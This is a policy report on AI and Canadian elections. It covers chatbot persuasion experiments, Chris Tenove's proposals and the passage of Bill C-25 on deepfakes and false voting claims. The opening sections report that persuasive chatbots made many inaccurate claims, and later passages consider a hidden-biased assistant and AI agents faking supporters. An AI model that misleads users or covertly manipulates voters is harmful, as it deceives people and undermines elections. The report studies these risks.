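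A conversation with a chatbot was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one test and 52% more persuasive in another. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Using personal data added less than one point to the effect. The most persuasive strategy was to give many facts and pieces of evidence. Under the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

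People with little money can also produce this kind of persuasion. When the researchers had a small, freely available model generate several replies and send the one most likely to persuade, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger commercial model. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released far more capable ones, so the measured effects may understate what is possible now.

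These results weaken the claim that AI is not clearly more persuasive, at least when people talk with it at length. They are much less relevant to fake videos or mass-produced posts. The closest older equivalent to these conversations is a campaign volunteer arguing with voters on the doorstep. Simon and Altay cite research suggesting that AI can persuade each person it talks to as well as a human can, but that traditional campaigning can still reach large numbers of people more easily because few voters will choose to talk to a political chatbot.

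Hackenburg and colleagues call voters' limited attention a "critical bottleneck". The experiments avoided that problem by recruiting people to take part. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

### From an experiment to an election: an illustration

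A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a million people vote in a race between candidates A and B, who start with equal support. A chatbot argues for A, and one in ten of B's supporters who talk to it switches sides, roughly as in the Canadian experiment. The number of switchers is then B's 500,000 supporters multiplied by the share who talk to the chatbot, divided by ten. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because B loses one and A gains one.

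| Share of B's supporters who talk to the chatbot | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 350 | 0.07 percentage points |
| 7% | 3,500 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 25% | 12,500 | 2.5 percentage points |

The middle row uses Simon and Altay's survey figure that 7% of people use generative AI for political news and information. Even this is a high estimate of exposure, because asking for news is not the same as having a long talk with a chatbot that supports a candidate. The top row assumes that one in ten of those people has such a talk. In both rows, a 10-point effect in the experiment moves the margin by less than one point.

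The real effect could be smaller still. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and 30% of the effect lasted, as Lin reports for the United States, the number of switchers would fall from 3,500 to 1,050. B could also use a chatbot. The two Canadian chatbots were about equally effective, so similar campaigns would largely cancel each other out.

The effect would matter if the race were close enough. Canada elects its members of parliament district by district, and a few hundred voters switching sides in one district can decide a seat. The effect would also matter if a popular assistant favoured one side, because it would already have many users. de la Fuente and colleagues report that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily, though few knowingly ask them about politics. The bottom row shows what could happen if that many people had a persuasive conversation with a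 one-sided assistant. Users who noticed the bias would probably resist it, as the experiment with warnings suggests, so a hidden bias would be more dangerous than an open one.

### From "manageable" to "a major challenge"

In their later journal article, Tenove and colleagues still say that AI has not decisively changed any election outcome. But they add that "experimental evidence and real-world cases" suggest it is likely to be "a major challenge for democracy in Canada and globally". The abstract doesn't name the experiments. The chatbot studies would support this claim well, but the earlier studies of tailored messages would offer little support.

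The article differs from the 2024 report mostly in emphasis. A major challenge can still be manageable, and the report had already warned policymakers against complacency. The article also keeps the report's three categories of harmful use. But the report assessed the risks AI "currently" posed, while the article also considers future risks.

The new evidence changes one part of the argument, because long conversations with chatbots appear more persuasive than the written messages researchers had tested before. This finding still fits the claim that AI makes old tactics cheaper, since no party could afford to send a well-informed volunteer to spend nine minutes with every opposing voter. The savings may therefore matter more for conversation than for fake images, which were already cheap to make.

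Whether the danger was "manageable" also depended on governments acting. Tenove and colleagues now think that Canada could adopt some disclosure and content rules in the near term, but that comprehensive regulation is unlikely unless the political context changes significantly. If they are right, the danger could become harder to manage even without further improvements in the technology.

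## What does he want Canada to do about it?

Chris Tenove thinks election law should target harmful uses of AI, not the use of AI itself. On this view, a campaign does nothing wrong by drafting a leaflet with a chatbot, but a forged recording of a candidate is harmful even if a human mimic made it. In his May 2026 testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, he said the core problem was misleading content, "not necessarily that it is AI-generated". He wanted regulators to focus on what people try to do with the content, such as misinforming voters about how to vote or harassing a candidate.

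### Three kinds of policy

Tenove and colleagues divide the possible responses into disclosure measures, content prohibitions and takedowns, and comprehensive regulation of AI systems. Disclosure measures give voters or officials information, such as a label on a synthetic video or a public registry of political advertisements. Content rules ban particular material, such as a false polling date, and may let an official order its removal. Comprehensive regulation requires the companies that build and run AI systems to reduce risks before anyone misuses a product.

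The article argues that Canada needs a "governance ecosystem" instead of one policy. No single policy deals with deception, pollution and harassment together. Labelling AI-generated content does little for a woman whose face appears in a sexualised fake, and a ban on knowingly spreading falsehoods doesn't cover a chatbot's accidental error about a date. AI regulation may make companies more careful, but someone still has to pursue the person who posted a forgery.

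The article uses a "multiple-streams" framework, a common tool in the study of policy-making, to judge which policies Canada might adopt. In this framework, governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. The article concludes from the politics that Canada is likely to adopt some disclosure and content rules soon, but not comprehensive regulation.

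Canada's existing institutions help explain the difference. Parliament can add a content ban to the Canada Elections Act in a few paragraphs, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections can already enforce the Act. Comprehensive regulation would need a new framework. In October 2024, Ibañez, McKay and Tenove noted in Policy Options that a federal Online Harms Act and bills on privacy and AI were under discussion. Nineteen months later, Tenove told the committee that Canada still lacked independent regulators for both platforms and AI.

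### British Columbia as a test

British Columbia had already tried several of these policies. In 2023 its legislature gave Elections BC, the provincial election agency, power to act against false information about voting and clear misrepresentations of candidates, such as false claims that they face criminal charges. Elections BC can require media organisations and social media platforms to stop transmitting such material. If they don't do enough, it can impose monetary penalties or pursue prosecution.

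The parties also agreed to a voluntary code of practice, developed with Elections BC and the province's privacy commissioner. They promised not to mislead the public by impersonating politicians or passing off AI-generated content as human work. A separate law, the Intimate Images Protection Act, makes it easier for anyone, including candidates, to seek damages or demand removal when someone shares intimate images of them without consent.

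In a survey shortly before the 2024 provincial campaign, Ibañez, McKay and Tenove also asked people what would work. Only 34.7% thought a voluntary code on the misuse of AI would be very or somewhat effective, while 63% thought laws enforced by a body such as Elections BC would be. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although the sample came from a commercial panel and was not random. The answers are predictions, so they measure respondents' confidence in enforcement rather than its results.

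British Columbia's experience with privacy is a reason for caution about enforced law too. The province requires political parties to get consent before collecting personal information, but a 2019 investigation by its privacy commissioner found that they generally collected too much without proper consent.

The election was a weak test of the new takedown power. Tenove told the committee that a few cases of false information about the election had spread, but that Elections BC had found other ways to deal with them and never ordered anyone to stop transmitting. The power may have made platforms more willing to cooperate, but there is no way to tell from an election in which the agency didn't use it.

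### A "security patch" for federal law

The federal government introduced Bill C-25 on 26 March 2026, partly to close a gap in the law on impersonation. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2019), it was an offence to pose as an election official or party representative, or to get someone else to do so, with intent to mislead. This didn't cover a person who made a fake video of a party leader, because that person wasn't posing as anybody. Stéphane Perrault, the Chief Electoral Officer, had pointed out this gap in a report, which CTV News covered in *Chief electoral officer proposes legislative changes to crack down on deepfakes*.

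Tenove compared the bill to a "security patch" for electoral software. He said it fixed important weaknesses and Parliament should pass it promptly, possibly with some changes, but the "operating system" still needed a larger update. He supported its provisions on deepfakes, on publications that falsely claim to come from a party or election official, and on false claims about voting. He also described gaps in how it covered synthetic content, false claims, chatbots and AI agents.

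### Should synthetic content carry a label?

Perrault had suggested labelling all synthetic content in electoral communications. Labels would directly address his report's warning that deepfakes can "make it difficult for a voter to know what is real". At the hearing, the Conservative MP Blaine Calkins asked Tenove whether it wouldn't be more valuable to tell people when they are seeing AI-generated content than to regulate the content.

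Tenove thought labels on synthetic content might help but were not essential "at this time". He said people use AI for everything from light editing to complete fabrication, so regulators would struggle to decide where on that range a piece of content falls. They also lack reliable tools for detecting synthetic content, which would make it hard to catch people who left off the label. He added that much of this content is obviously fabricated and causes no problem.

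The study of images from the 2025 federal election supports him on detection, since even a detector trained for the purpose missed many AI-generated pictures. Labels also depend on people being honest about their use of AI. If most campaigns labelled their AI-generated content and a forger didn't, some voters might trust the forgery more because it had no label.

Eve Gaumond, a lawyer and doctoral student at the Université de Montréal, proposed a narrower rule to the same committee. Parties would have to disclose advertising that AI had generated or considerably altered. She also wanted parties that use chatbots to contact voters to disclose the instructions they gave the chatbot and the list of voters it reached. Parties already have to register automated phone calls and hand over the script. Her advertising rule would rely much less on detection, because a party knows how it made its own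 advertisements, but someone would still have to define "considerably".

Tenove suggested that if someone deceptively presents unlabelled synthetic content as real, the missing label could count as legal evidence that they meant to mislead.

### Can anyone prove intent?

Bill C-25 prohibited false statements about voting only when the speaker knew they were false and intended to affect the results or disrupt the election. Duff Conacher, co-founder of the campaign group Democracy Watch, said this made the ban unenforceable. He said the Chief Electoral Officer and the Commissioner had testified in 2018 that proving intent was "essentially impossible". Conacher wanted a ban on all knowingly false claims about elections and policy-making, enforced by people fully independent of politicians.

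Tenove accepted that the requirement was a "significant burden" but thought it appropriate because it protects freedom of expression. He said an investigator could look for a history of strategic falsehoods, or evidence that someone deliberately passed off synthetic content as real.

Both methods work best on a known person with a record. They would do little against the hidden Telegram account that spread the Slovak recording, because investigators have to identify a suspect before they can show what the suspect intended. Conacher's alternative would leave the same problem, since he would still require proof that the person knew the claim was false.

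His broader ban would also require officials to judge many more political statements. Holly Ann Garnett, who studies elections at the Royal Military College of Canada, warned that the line between true and false is not always clear, and that people in other countries have abused the power to decide what is false. She thought the bill struck the right balance by covering only claims about the electoral process.

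Garnett was less sure that the ban would achieve much. Canada is one of the few countries with such a ban in its election law, and she has found very little evidence in her comparative research that these laws have the intended effect. She doubted that they were enough to improve public debate, and recommended longer-term investment in civic education and political institutions. Tenove can still defend the ban, because stopping the spread of a false polling date protects people's votes even if debate gets no better. Garnett's doubt is a more serious problem for anyone who expects election law to improve deliberation.

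### Taking false material down

Prosecution comes too late to help a voter who hears a forged recording two days before an election. Tenove told the committee that neither the Chief Electoral Officer nor the Commissioner could require anyone to remove prohibited material promptly. The Commissioner can ask a platform to act but has no real authority to compel it. He proposed giving the Commissioner the same power to require removal that Elections BC has, covering both illegal impersonation and false claims about the electoral process.

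Such orders would have to rest on less proof than a conviction requires. Tenove spoke of content that "appears to be intentionally spreading false claims", and an official could decide within hours whether a post fits that description. But the official might sometimes suppress an honest or accurate post in the last days of a campaign, when an appeal might come too late to matter. Tenove did not tell the committee what evidence the official would need or how an appeal would work.

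Another witness, the constitutional lawyer Gerald Chipeur, had already objected that the bill let the Commissioner compel testimony without a judge's approval. An order to remove political speech would strengthen that objection.

Foreign platforms are another difficulty. The Conservative MP Grant Jackson asked how the power would work with WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Tenove replied that fines might not be enough and that Canada might need other ways to stop transmission within the country. He offered to think it through and get back to Jackson.

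### Chatbots, agents and voter data

Tenove's proposals for chatbots are mainly about disclosure. He wants AI services to document and report all political advertising spending and to follow new transparency rules, comparable to the federal requirement that social media platforms keep advertising registries.

Hause Lin's policy brief for Mila, a Montreal AI institute, identifies a related gap in federal election law, which does not yet cover chatbots that campaigns use for advertising or persuasion. The brief proposes regulating paid chatbot distribution as advertising and requiring year-round notices that tell users they are talking to an AI and who sponsors it. This would help with a party's persuasive chatbot, but not with a general assistant that gives the wrong voting date, because no sponsor paid for that answer. For that problem, Tenove looks to broader transparency rules that would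 let the public see what AI services tell Canadians.

Tenove asked MPs to make sure the law holds people responsible when they use AI agents for prohibited activities. He also wanted a responsible person or organisation behind every contribution. Peter Loewen, a political scientist and dean at Cornell University, told the committee that existing rules may not be enough because they assume that speech costs money. Canada limits the influence of outside groups by controlling who may campaign and how much they spend. By Garnett's figures, a group could spend about $630,000 nationally if an election were held in 2026.

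Loewen pointed out that an agent is neither a person nor an organisation and can distribute messages at almost no cost. He said spending limits would soon be "fighting last year's war". Tenove agreed, and added that agents can make a coordinated message look like spontaneous opinion. An operator who runs thousands of fake supporters for a few hundred dollars would never come near the limit. Operators could be held responsible regardless of how much they spent, but officials would still have to identify them.

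Tenove therefore argued that election law needs support from wider regulation of platforms and AI, which could oblige companies to reduce harm across their services. He also wanted stronger protection for the data that parties hold on voters. Chipeur told the committee that thousands of people already have the voter lists and that no harm had resulted, and he feared that privacy rules would stop politicians from contacting constituents. Tenove replied that people worry less about the lists than about the other data parties attach to them, which a party could use to manipulate voters or lose in a cyberattack. He thought the law should give citizens a right to protection, with some outside oversight, instead of leaving it to each party's discretion.

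### What Parliament passed

The House committee finished amending Bill C-25 on 2 June 2026, a week after Tenove testified. The Senate made no changes (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), and the bill received royal assent on 18 June.

The *Canada Elections Act* (2000), as amended, makes it an offence to create or distribute certain images and recordings with intent to mislead. The offence covers an image or voice imitation that people are likely to mistake for the real person, and an audio recording that falsely represents what the person said. Those protected include election officials, party leaders, candidates, and contestants for a nomination or party leadership. The ban also applies outside Canada and between campaigns.

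The offence follows Tenove's main principle because its wording doesn't mention AI and would apply equally to a human mimic. It would cover a forgery like the Slovak recording, which imitated a party leader. It could also apply to a video described in BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*, in which a fake Mark Carney calls for a ban on cars.

Someone who makes a deepfake has a defence if they can establish that it was "manifestly" parody or satire. The English text of the defence originally left out audio recordings, and the committee added them on the advice of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. The offence of publishing material that falsely claims to come from a party, candidate or election official has a similar exception. The ban on false statements about voting has no separate exception, so a satirist would have to rely on the requirement to prove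 knowledge and intent.

That ban covers who may vote, how to register, where, when and how to vote, who is running, how someone becomes a candidate, how officials count votes, and the results. Chipeur objected to including results because he thought comments made after an election couldn't affect it and that people with honest doubts might have to defend themselves. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs rejected a Conservative amendment to remove results from the list by seven votes to four. A government official gave the example of a candidate who falsely declares victory before the count is finished.

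Perrault had also wanted the ban to cover an intent to delegitimize elections. Tenove was sympathetic, though he thought the wording might need narrowing. Parliament did not add it. A lie told after the count only to destroy trust in the result may therefore fall outside the ban, even though Tenove's theory treats lost trust as a harm in itself.

| What Tenove supported or asked for | What Parliament did |
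|---|---|
| A ban on misleading deepfakes of candidates and officials | Adopted |
| A wider ban on false claims about voting | Adopted |
| Power for the Commissioner to order removal | Not adopted |
| Reporting and transparency rules for chatbots | Not among the main changes the government announced |
| Responsibility for the acts of AI agents | No wording specific to agents, but the deepfake ban also covers anyone who "causes" a fake to be created |
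| Stronger protection for voter data | Partly adopted: parties' privacy policies must include safeguards, notice of serious breaches and a ban on selling data |

The Act did strengthen the Commissioner in other ways. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) backgrounder says she can share information with foreign partners and, in administrative investigations, summon witnesses without first going to court. The maximum administrative penalty, which she can impose without a prosecution, rose from $1,500 to $25,000 for individuals and from $5,000 to $100,000 for organisations.

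But the higher penalties do not apply to deepfakes or false statements about voting. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026) omits both offences from the list of violations that carry administrative penalties, so punishing them requires a prosecution and proof of intent in court. This strengthens Conacher's objection and leaves the Commissioner without a quick response to a fake that appears just before voting day.

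The Act also does little about harassment that deceives nobody. Someone who posts a sexualised image of a candidate and openly calls it fake may have no intent to mislead. Tenove told MPs that criminal law and platform regulation were better suited to such abuse, and pointed to Bill C-16, which dealt with intimate images shared without consent. According to the Governor General of Canada's *Royal Assent Ceremony* (2026), that bill became law on the same day as Bill C-25.
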